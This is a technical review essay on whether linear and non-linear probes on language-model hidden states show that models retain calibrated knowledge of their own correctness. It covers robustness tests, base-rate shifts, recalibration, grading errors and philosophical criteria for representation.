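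A probe's failure under negation may therefore mean only that it was applied too early in the model. This doesn't explain the results on LLaMA 30B, where the probes were applied near the end. Those results may differ because the model is older, the training statements are different or the classifier is more flexible. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend routinely testing any supposed signal of truth with negation and other simple logical rules, and the layer results suggest doing so at every layer.

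### Whether the probe or the model failed

When a probe trained on ordinary statements fails on altered versions of them, there are four possible explanations. Telling them apart requires testing whether a new probe trained on the altered statements succeeds and whether the model itself can still judge those statements.

| | Model still judges correctly | Model now judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New probe works | The old probe learned a property that normally goes with truth | The hidden states carry the information, but the output does not express it |
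| New probe fails | The information is in a form or place that the probe cannot use | The model has probably stopped tracking the truth |

Retained calibration is a claim of the upper-right kind. The gap that Laubrock found in base models on negated statements belongs there too.

None of the three studies made all the measurements. Levinstein and Herrmann did not ask LLaMA 30B to judge the negated statements, so they can't rule out that the model handled negation badly. Haller and colleagues trained new probes and asked the models for their judgment, but did not apply old probes to the changed text. Poulis and colleagues used old and new probes but did not ask for the models' judgment.

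### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues also changed the form of statements while keeping their meaning. They made one to five typing errors per statement, inserted stray punctuation at intervals from 25 down to 5 characters, rearranged clauses into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements.

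They compared linear and non-linear probes with the model's own judgment. To measure that judgment, they gave the model six examples, asked whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. All three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original Azaria and Mitchell statements with Llama 3.1 8B.

The paper summarises the losses as slopes, which measure how fast AUROC falls as average perplexity rises. Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to the model. A more negative slope means a faster loss. The table gives the slopes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements for five of the instruction-tuned models.

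| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

These slopes can't be read directly as a loss of AUROC. The paper calls them standardised, but the steepest slope it reports is −5.30, for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. With a single predictor, a fully standardised slope is a correlation and can't go below −1.

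Comparing slopes between models is also risky. Suppose the same typos lower the AUROC of two models by 0.10 but raise the average perplexity of one by 50 and of the other by 100. The second model's slope will be half as steep even though its AUROC fell just as much. The steep slope for the 70-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more fragile. Gemma's flat slopes could mean that its hidden states are robust, or that the probes worked poorly from the start, so their AUROC had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for the second reason, as its AUROC started at 0.59.

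Comparing columns within a row is safer because all three methods share the same text and perplexities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own judgment deteriorated at least as fast as the probes. New probes and the model both failed, which suggests that the model had partly lost the ability to distinguish true from false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes deteriorated much faster than the model's judgment, so the model could still use some information that the probes could not. This may be because Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered text, while a model may need more layers to interpret garbled words.

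Perplexity also does not explain every loss. Translating the statements barely changed their perplexity but lowered the AUROC of the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B more than their perplexity would predict. Some of that loss may come from translation errors that changed a statement's meaning.

To see whether firmer knowledge is more robust, Haller and colleagues repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. The probe's slope was no flatter on these questions (−0.67) than on the full set (−0.53). They conclude that a correct answer does not imply a robust representation. But the model had answered the questions in their original form, so the test doesn't show whether it would have answered the altered versions correctly. If the typos made the knowledge unavailable to the model, a probe should not be expected to find it.

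### Adding reasoning steps

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made statements harder to verify. One series starts with the location of a single city and adds negation, a second fact, and then counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Another series contains equations with one, two or three operations, and half of the equations give a result that is wrong by 1 to 10. They tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The results here are for Llama 3.1 8B.

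Probes trained on single facts worked on statements that combined two facts but much less well on those that required counting. Training on harder statements did not solve the problem. A probe trained to check counts over two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0 on such statements and about 0.6 on those with five cities. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored about 0.65 on three. These results fit the failure of probes trained on trivia to work on word problems.

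About 0.25 of the total drop of 0.40 comes from the new type of statement, since even a new probe trained on the five-city statements reached only about 0.75. The other 0.15 or so is a failure of transfer, from using a probe trained on the old type. Nearly all of the 0.25 drop appears as soon as the list grows from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can avoid counting by checking whether both are in the named country.

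This leaves open whether the information was absent or just hard to read. The model saw only the finished statement and could not write out a count, so it may never have worked out whether the statement was true. Adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt lowered the new probes' scores on the hardest counting statements, but it let probes trained on arithmetic work almost perfectly on simple facts. Probes trained on bare statements often did worse when the prompt contained the question, so a probe can also depend on the wording of the prompt.

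These results are weaker evidence about correctness probes than about truth probes. A truth probe ought to keep working when typos or extra steps confuse the model, because the statement is still true. But a correctness probe's label depends on whether the model answers correctly, so confusing the model can change it. A probe that tracked the model's real chance of success would then predict more failures, and its AUROC need not fall. Testing this would require grading the model's answers to each altered question, which neither study did.

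### Correlations planted in the training data

The tests so far change the text that a model reads, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, changed what the model had learned. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of half of them. To tie surnames to attributes with strength $\rho$, they gave each person the attribute value assigned to their surname with probability $\rho$, and otherwise drew one at random from all possible values.

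When $\rho$ was 0, some methods detected the models' false answers well. As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, all of them became much worse, including linear probes and several scores based on the models' output probabilities. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

Part of this failure was unavoidable. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and $\rho = 0.9$. For a person who was not in the training data, the city that goes with the surname is correct with probability

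$$0.9 + \frac{0.1}{100} = 0.901$$

A model that gives this city with 90% confidence is well calibrated. Its errors are the exceptions, and nothing in the question or the training data identifies them, so no predictor of its errors can exceed an AUROC of 0.5 on new people. Such confident errors are therefore not evidence that a model has lost its calibrated uncertainty.

The model could still distinguish people it had learned about from people it had not. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by training models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and correctly answered fewer questions about familiar ones. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. A strong correlation seems to make the model rely less on the distinction between remembering and guessing,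 which is the most important one for a correctness probe.

For evidence from real training data, they used SimpleQA and measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, models including GPT-5 rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, detection worsened steadily as overlap increased, and most methods were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This comparison is less secure than the experiment with surnames because questions about frequently paired names may differ in other ways.

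### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such errors directly. A model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, which they call an associated hallucination. If the model has no information about a person and names a plausible city, they call the answer an unassociated hallucination.

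To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model's attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of correct answers and errors. The table compares the AUROC of the probe on the last token's hidden state with the AUROCs of two simpler predictors, the probability of the answer and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

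| Predictor | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Their sorting method guarantees part of this result, because every error it labels associated depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, and no error it labels unassociated does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results. As separate evidence, they report that disrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token also affects associated errors and correct answers similarly.

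The probe's high scores on unassociated errors could come mostly from how well known the subject is, since in Llama the probe beats page views, a simple measure of fame, by only 0.06. Associated errors break the correlation between fame and correctness because, like correct answers, they mostly concern well-known subjects. On these errors, page views have no predictive value, but the probe still reaches 0.69. The hidden states therefore contain a modest signal about correctness that fame does not explain. The paper's claim that they mainly reflect recall should not be taken to mean that they contain nothing else.

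A test of refusals shows the same overlap in the model's behaviour. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had led to associated errors at about the same rate as questions it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

### How the mix of errors inflates a score

An ordinary test set counts both kinds of error together. If a fraction $q$ of the errors are associated, then a probe's overall AUROC is

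$$A = q\,A_{\text{assoc}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{unassoc}}$$

because each pair used to calculate AUROC contains one correct answer and one error of either kind. In Llama's answers, $q$ was only 0.16, so the score mostly reflects the easier kind of error.

An ideal recall detector shows how misleading this can be. It would always detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, but could not distinguish a correct memory from a false association. It would give correct answers and associated errors the same score, and unassociated errors a lower one. Its AUROC would therefore be 0.5 on associated errors and 1 on unassociated errors. The table shows its overall AUROC for different mixes of the two error types, alongside the result of combining the Llama probe's two AUROCs.

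| Associated share of errors | Recall detector | Llama probe scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 16% (all questions) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 29% (most popular subjects) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column is probably optimistic, because the two scores come from probes trained separately on each kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture of both kinds, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

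The recall detector can have an ECE of zero, like the earlier probe that detects only difficulty. It classes 4,912 answers as recalled, and 71% of them are correct. It therefore gives each of them a 0.71 probability of being correct, including the 1,406 associated errors, and gives every other answer 0. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately. Separate reporting matters most for questions about well-known subjects, where associated errors are most common and people may be least likely to check the answer.

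## How a probe's probabilities depend on its training data

The recall detector in the last example outputs 0.71 because 71% of the answers that Llama seemed to recall in one dataset were correct. In a dataset with more associated errors, a smaller share would be correct, but the detector would still output 0.71. All probes get their probabilities from their training data in this way, so accurate probabilities alone do not show that the model computed them.

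### What log loss teaches a probe

The loss used to fit a logistic regression, called log loss, pushes a probe's outputs towards the success rates in its training data. Take all the training answers that look the same to the probe, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of them are correct. If the probe gives them probability $p$, their average loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is zero when $p = q$, so the loss is lowest when the probability equals the observed success rate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives this property as the reason its probe's raw outputs are calibrated. The argument applies regardless of what the probe detects, so low ECE on held-out questions from the same dataset shows mainly that the fitting worked.

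A probe's probabilities can be badly calibrated even when the training and test sets have the same base rate. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four instruction-tuned models to judge whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. Half the answers were correct in both the training and test sets, so a constant output of 0.5 would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The probes' raw outputs had an average ECE of 0.341. Some of the error may come from test questions rewritten in styles absent from the training data. Overfitting is another likely cause, because each probe had only 800 training statements, fewer than its number of weights, and could learn extreme probabilities that do not hold for new statements.

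A probe that is calibrated across many questions can also be far off on a single one. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe on Qwen3-14B was calibrated across trivia questions, but its average output over ten answers to a question typically differed from the model's true success rate on that question by 0.19. The share of correct answers among ten graded ones was off by only 0.08.

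### When only the base rate changes

Let $f_+(s)$ and $f_-(s)$ describe how a probe's scores are distributed among right and wrong answers, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{f_+(s)}{f_-(s)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Now suppose that a new dataset has a different base rate $\pi'$, but right answers still score as right answers did before, and wrong answers as wrong answers did. Then $f_+$ and $f_-$ cancel when we divide the new odds by the old ones:

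$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a probe is trained on a dataset where the model answers 60% of questions correctly and used on one where it answers 20% correctly. The base-rate odds of a correct answer fall from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of six. If the probe outputs a probability of 0.80, the odds are 4. Dividing by six gives odds of 4/6, so the probability should be 0.40. The table shows the same case in counts, for a probe with only two possible outputs and 1,000 answers in each dataset.

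| | Probe output 0.80 | Probe output 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Training set (60% right) | 480 right, 120 wrong | 120 right, 280 wrong |
| New set (20% right) | 160 right, 240 wrong | 40 right, 560 wrong |
| Correct probability in new set | 0.40 | 0.07 |

In both datasets, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones get the higher score, so the AUROC is 0.75 in both, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. The correction divides all the odds by 6, which for a logistic regression means subtracting $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ from the constant $b$. The weights $w$ and the order of the answers stay the same.

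If the assumption holds, the correction needs no new graded answers. On the new set, 40% of answers get the higher score, and solving $0.8\pi' + 0.3(1-\pi') = 0.4$ gives $\pi' = 0.2$. But verifying the assumption requires grading some answers.

### When the scores change meaning

The assumption holds when, for example, a researcher balances a dataset by discarding right answers at random. A new dataset usually contains different kinds of questions, and the formula can then make calibration worse. The probe that reads only difficulty outputs 0.9 for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones. If the share of easy questions falls from 50% to 10% while the model still gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, the model's accuracy drops from 55% to 27%, but the probe stays perfectly calibrated. The base-rate correction would change the probe's outputs to 0.73 and 0.07 and raise its ECE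 from 0 to 0.13.

A probe that stays calibrated when the base rate changes has passed a harder test than one calibrated on familiar questions, but it may still be using only question-side information.

Other shifts break the probabilities in ways that no single factor can repair. One score often covers several groups of answers with different success rates:

$$P(\text{right}\mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\, P(\text{right}\mid s, g)$$

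Suppose half the answers that a probe scores 0.7 in its training data are recalled facts, of which 90% are right, and half are guesses by association, of which 50% are right. If guesses make up 90% of the answers with this score in a new dataset, 54% of those answers will be right, so the score is too high. Another score may cover a different mixture and need correcting upward.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports that inputs on which a model is similarly confident can have different calibration errors, which an overall figure understates. The same problem occurs with probes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe trained on MMLU had an ECE of only 0.030 on that dataset. The researchers asked each question with its options in four different orders. On questions where the model's usual answer depended on the order, the probe's outputs averaged 0.57, but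 only 42% of the answers were right. The probe's ECE would be higher on a test set with more of these questions, even if nothing else changed.

### Calibration measured on new datasets

The same study has the most detailed measurements of a probe's calibration outside its training data. The researchers fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. They then applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions and to the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

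Their figures let us estimate how much error the base rate alone would cause. The components of the Brier score on TriviaQA imply that the probe's output averaged about 0.89 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. If those averages held elsewhere, the average output would be $0.89\pi' + 0.30(1-\pi')$. The ECE would be the distance between this and $\pi'$, since a changed base rate makes all the outputs wrong in the same direction. The table's third column gives this estimate.

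| Test set | Model's accuracy | ECE expected from base rate alone | Measured ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.27 | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.09 | 0.398 | 0.864 |

The model's accuracy was 46 points lower on EntityQuestions than on TriviaQA, but the probe's probabilities remained about as accurate. Its scores must have fallen along with the model's chance of success, as in the example with fewer easy questions. The probe may be detecting how familiar the model is with a question's subject. It was much better at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. The study has no external probe or question-only text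 baseline to show how much of the information the probe uses is specific to the model.

On SimpleQA, the probe's ECE of 0.075 was larger than the model's accuracy, although it looks low. Its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.061 it would have scored by always predicting the base rate.

The paper attributes the failure on MATH-500 to the higher accuracy there, 0.94 compared with 0.73 on TriviaQA. By the estimate above, this difference explains less than a quarter of the error. The rest arose because a given score no longer corresponded to the same probability of success, although the probe still ranked the answers well. This comparison covers only the 70% of answers in which the model stated a confidence the researchers could parse.

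Choices made in fitting the probe also affect these numbers. The researchers compared 40 versions of the probe, with different layers or penalties, whose Brier scores on TriviaQA validation questions were within 0.005 of the best. The worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. A researcher who looked only at TriviaQA could not have known which version to choose. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same hidden states halved the ECE on NQ-open, from 0.079 to 0.039. The model is the same in every case, so these differences come from the fitting. All these probes were still far better calibrated than Qwen's stated confidence, whose ECE was between 0.436 and 0.661 on the three datasets.

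Two other studies find a similar limit. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes generalized fairly well to new datasets from the same domain but not consistently to other domains. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and measured how well their scores identify unreliable answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier of Azaria and Mitchell's design scored 0.63 on familiar data but 0.32 when trained on one dataset from a different task. Llama's probability for its own answer, which requires no probe training, scored 0.57. Linear probes fitted to each new dataset worked well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correctness changes from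 one dataset to another, which a base-rate correction cannot fix.

### Recalibrating with a few graded answers

When a probe still ranks answers well on a new dataset, a small set of graded answers can often repair its probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two parameters:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + c\right)$$

The base-rate correction is the special case $a = 1$. Any positive $a$ preserves the order of the answers and therefore the AUROC. *LProp* (2026) fits this kind of curve to the risk scores of question-answering agents, using only 103 to 123 graded examples.

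Xiao and colleagues measured the effect with a fine-tuned language model instead of a probe. Their predictor, trained on graded MMLU answers, had an ECE of 0.105 on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained directly on about 10,000 graded TriviaQA answers. The AUROC was 0.896 both before and after recalibration, so the predictor's ability to rank answers had transferred and only its probabilities needed rescaling.

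Recalibration was less successful in the medical study. Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible series of steps, lowered it only to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues had about 100 statements for fitting the curves, and a more flexible curve can fit the noise in such a small sample. They also had only about 100 statements for the final test, and a small test set inflates ECE. The Qwen3-14B probe that had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers had ECEs between 0.028 and 0.053 on random samples of 500.

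Xiao and colleagues' result is useful to people who want a predictor, but it is little evidence that the model itself is calibrated. A curve fitted to graded answers can turn any informative ranking into calibrated probabilities, including a ranking by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. After recalibration, a low ECE shows that the scores rank answers and that the graded sample was representative.

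The ECE on new data before any recalibration is therefore the useful evidence about the model. If one direction in the hidden states encoded the model's chance of success on a fixed scale, a probe that found it would not need new labels for each dataset. Without new labels, the Qwen3-14B probe comes close to being calibrated on EntityQuestions but fails on mathematics. The model may still have calibrated uncertainty about mathematics, because the probe may have learned a quantity that tracks success only on factual questions. The study can't show whether either model retained calibrated uncertainty from its base version, because it did not fit a probe to the base versions. Tan and colleagues' mapping back to the base model, which used no graded answers, is better evidence on this point.

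### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A cautious user may not need probabilities at all, only a limit on how many wrong answers get through. Conformal prediction provides one. Given a set of graded answers, it chooses a threshold $\tau$ on the probe's score $s$ so that

$$P(s > \tau \mid \text{answer is wrong}) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee applies to new wrong answers only if they resemble those used to set the threshold. To test it on answers from a different task, Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven datasets, aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, and tested on the seventh. They also tried a version that treats the tasks as a sample and sets a threshold that should hold for most new tasks. The table gives averages over the test tasks and the 80th percentile for wrong answers.

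| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | 80th percentile | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average but not reliably, since the 80th percentile was well above 30%. The multi-task version stayed below the target even at the 80th percentile, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers. Azizian and colleagues attribute these rejections to probe directions that do not match the new task. The small number of tasks probably contributes, because a method that must allow for unfamiliar tasks has to be conservative when it has data from only six.

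The guarantee also limits only the share of wrong answers that the probe accepts. Users usually care about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which still depends on the base rate, or how often the model is right. In the multi-task averages, the probe accepts 24% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. At those rates, 80% of accepted answers are right if the model gets 60% of questions right, but only 40% are if it gets 20% right.

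### Errors in the grades

A training grade can misstate a model's chance of success through luck or through a mistake. Luck does little harm. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $\mu$ and a researcher grades one sampled answer $y$ as 1 or 0, then for any stated probability $p$ chosen before the answer

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-y)^2\right] = (p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* shows. The last term does not depend on $p$, so the best output is still $\mu$.

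Grading mistakes do change the target. Suppose a grader rejects a fraction $r$ of right answers and accepts a fraction $v$ of wrong ones. Among answers with a true chance $p$ of being right, the share marked right is

$$(1-r)\,p + v\,(1-p)$$

If a grader marks 20% of correct answers wrong ($r = 0.2$) and no wrong answers correct ($v = 0$), an answer with a 0.9 chance of being correct has a 0.72 chance of being marked correct. A probe trained on these grades learns to output 0.72, and its measured ECE can be zero if the same grader marks the test set. When $r$ and $v$ are the same for all answers, the grading errors don't change how answers rank by their chance of being correct, as long as $r + v$ is below 1.

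Grading mistakes do more harm when they depend on an answer's length or format, because a probe can learn to predict them. Suppose 70% of 500 short answers and 70% of 500 long answers are correct. The grader marks every short answer accurately but rejects 30% of the correct long ones, perhaps because exact matching fails on full sentences. It therefore marks 70% of the short answers and 49% of the long ones as correct. A probe that detects only length and outputs these shares as its probabilities has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.61 against the grades, but an ECE of 0.105 and an AUROC of 0.5 against the truth.

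Language models that grade answers against a reference avoid many of these mistakes on short factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* audited 200 grades given by Qwen3-32B. String matching flagged 19 as suspicious, and manual review found that the model had graded 18 of those correctly. Most of the 18 answers were more specific than the reference, used another name for the same thing or differed in an accent. In the one real error, the model accepted the wrong football stadium as another name for the right one. In a separate sample of 500 answers, correcting two grades did not change the probe's ECE.

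These audits make large grading errors unlikely in that study, but they are weaker evidence against grading errors that correlate with the probe's errors. In the first audit, people reviewed only 44 of the 200 cases, chosen mostly because string matching had flagged them. The paper warns that the judge and the probe may fail together on obscure names or ambiguous questions.

Long answers are harder to grade. Stacey and colleagues scored the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B against several graders, including a language-model judge and AlignScore, a smaller model that estimates whether two texts agree in content. The table shows how much of the probe's score on familiar data carried over to new data.

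| Answers | New data | AlignScore | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Several datasets of a different task | 56% | 71% |
| Short | One dataset of a different task | 51% | 66% |
| Long | Several datasets, target left out | 9% | 42% |

On familiar data, the choice of grader hardly affected the scores, which were 0.63 and 0.68 for short answers and 0.32 and 0.33 for long ones. It considerably changed the conclusion about transfer, although 42% of a score of 0.33 is only 0.14. For long answers, using the judge's grades in training as well as testing also made the probes look much more robust. One possible reason is that a probe trained on a cruder grader learns patterns in its grades that don't predict correctness elsewhere.

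Statistical controls for length do not show whether a probe has learned the grader's mistakes. For example, the control that Subhnil and colleagues applied to reasoning traces removes the effect of length both when long traces fail more often and when the grader rejects more correct answers from long traces. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to regrade a random sample of answers at each length and check whether the grader's mistakes correlate with the probe's scores.

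## What is decodable, what is represented and what is used

A correctness probe is a classifier that researchers attach to the model from outside, even when the answers are graded perfectly and the probe transfers well. The claim that a model retains calibration is about the model itself, and it could mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Meaning for correctness |
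|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier can predict from the hidden states whether the model's answer is right |
| Represented | Part of the hidden state stands for the model's chance of being right, in a form that later layers could use, and it can be wrong about that chance |
| Used | The model's behaviour, such as when it refuses or how much confidence it states, depends on that part |

A forester can decode past rainfall from tree rings, but the tree doesn't use this record. A thermostat uses its sensor's reading to control the heating, so a faulty reading can explain why the heating runs in a warm room.

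*Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes information in a convenient format from information that can reach the parts of a system that would need it. In a language model, information passes only from earlier to later layers and from earlier to later tokens. A signal that first appears after the last layer can therefore affect only the choice of the next token.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the most detailed tests for these claims. She takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and pairs each with an experiment. She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. One of the conditions is use, so representation in her sense already includes the third claim in the table.

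Her information condition requires the hidden states to carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough to show this, because its loss sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the property $Z$ and the hidden state $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before observing the hidden state, $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $L$ is the probe's average log loss, all in bits. For the earlier probe that reads only difficulty, the initial uncertainty about correctness is 0.99 bits and the log loss is 0.60, so the hidden states carry at least 0.40 bits about correctness. The probe meets the condition using only information about the question.

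The use condition requires the model to use this information in its task. To test it, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property but leaves other properties unchanged. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular. The model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not show that the model had been using the subject's number.

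The choice of task matters when testing whether a model uses the correctness estimate that a probe decodes. A model that is only asked to answer a question has no obvious need for such an estimate, but it should be useful when the model can refuse, state its confidence or decide whether to look something up. If the model uses the estimate in these tasks, removing it should leave the answers as good as before, but refusals and stated confidence should no longer correlate with whether the answers are correct.

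Harding's last condition is that the hidden state can misrepresent the property, because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Her example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, moving the hidden state towards "noun" should make the model accept the sentence.

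A hidden state would clearly misrepresent correctness if it signaled a 90% chance of success on questions the model gets right 20% of the time, and led the model to answer confidently. Correcting the state should then make the model hedge or refuse, though it need not produce the right answer. A single wrong answer with a high probe score is not enough to show misrepresentation. The probe itself may be mistaken, and even if the model did estimate a 0.7 chance of being correct, 30% of answers with that estimate should be wrong.

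The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, look like natural examples of misrepresentation. Their hidden states resemble those of correct answers, which is a misrepresentation if the states represent "this answer is right". But the states are accurate if they represent "the model is recalling something about this subject", and in that case the model may have no representation of correctness. Results from a probe trained on grades can't show which description is right. Harding accepts that when researchers can't vary two properties separately, there may be no fact about which one the model represents.

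Intervening on a correctness direction can change the model's answer, and with it whether the answer is correct, which is what the direction is supposed to represent. Researchers therefore have to hold the answer fixed or grade the new one. Parts of speech do not have this problem, because "waltzes" remains a noun whatever researchers do to the model.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets closely related conditions for information and use but omits the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Dropping that condition would make retained calibration easier to establish, but the use condition, which is harder to meet, would still apply.

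### When a representation resembles a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, all matters of degree, for treating an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They consider a separate condition about error redundant, since anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value. The conditions concern the truth of statements, so they need some adapting to apply to correctness.

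Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. The tests with negated statements showed that accuracy alone can't identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also testing claims that nobody could know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". If the model is asked whether the number is even or odd and gives either answer, a correctness probe should output about 0.5. A probe that had learned only to predict high accuracy on astronomy questions would output a much higher value.

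Coherence requires a probe's values to be consistent with one another. Two wordings of a question that the model answers equally well should get the same correctness score, and the estimated chance of getting two questions both right should never exceed the chance of getting either one right alone. Researchers can test the second rule without graded answers. But a probe can pass without detecting correctness, just as contrast-consistent search found coherent values that did not track truth.

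Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, but correctness probes generally fail to transfer between factual recall and mathematics. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition. A model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. By the uniformity standard, the transfer results support at most a representation of correctness for factual questions.

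They test use by altering a belief and checking whether behaviour gets worse. If a researcher pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should start recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain. It is hard to know what change to expect, because this depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive, but its behaviour will differ between the two. Similarly, a model trained to sound confident might use its uncertainty to decide which details to leave vague. Changing that uncertainty would then alter its answers but not its stated confidence.

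### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights may succeed because it is good at learning, whatever the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a task that has random labels. Their main example was predicting parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. The measure they call selectivity is

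$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

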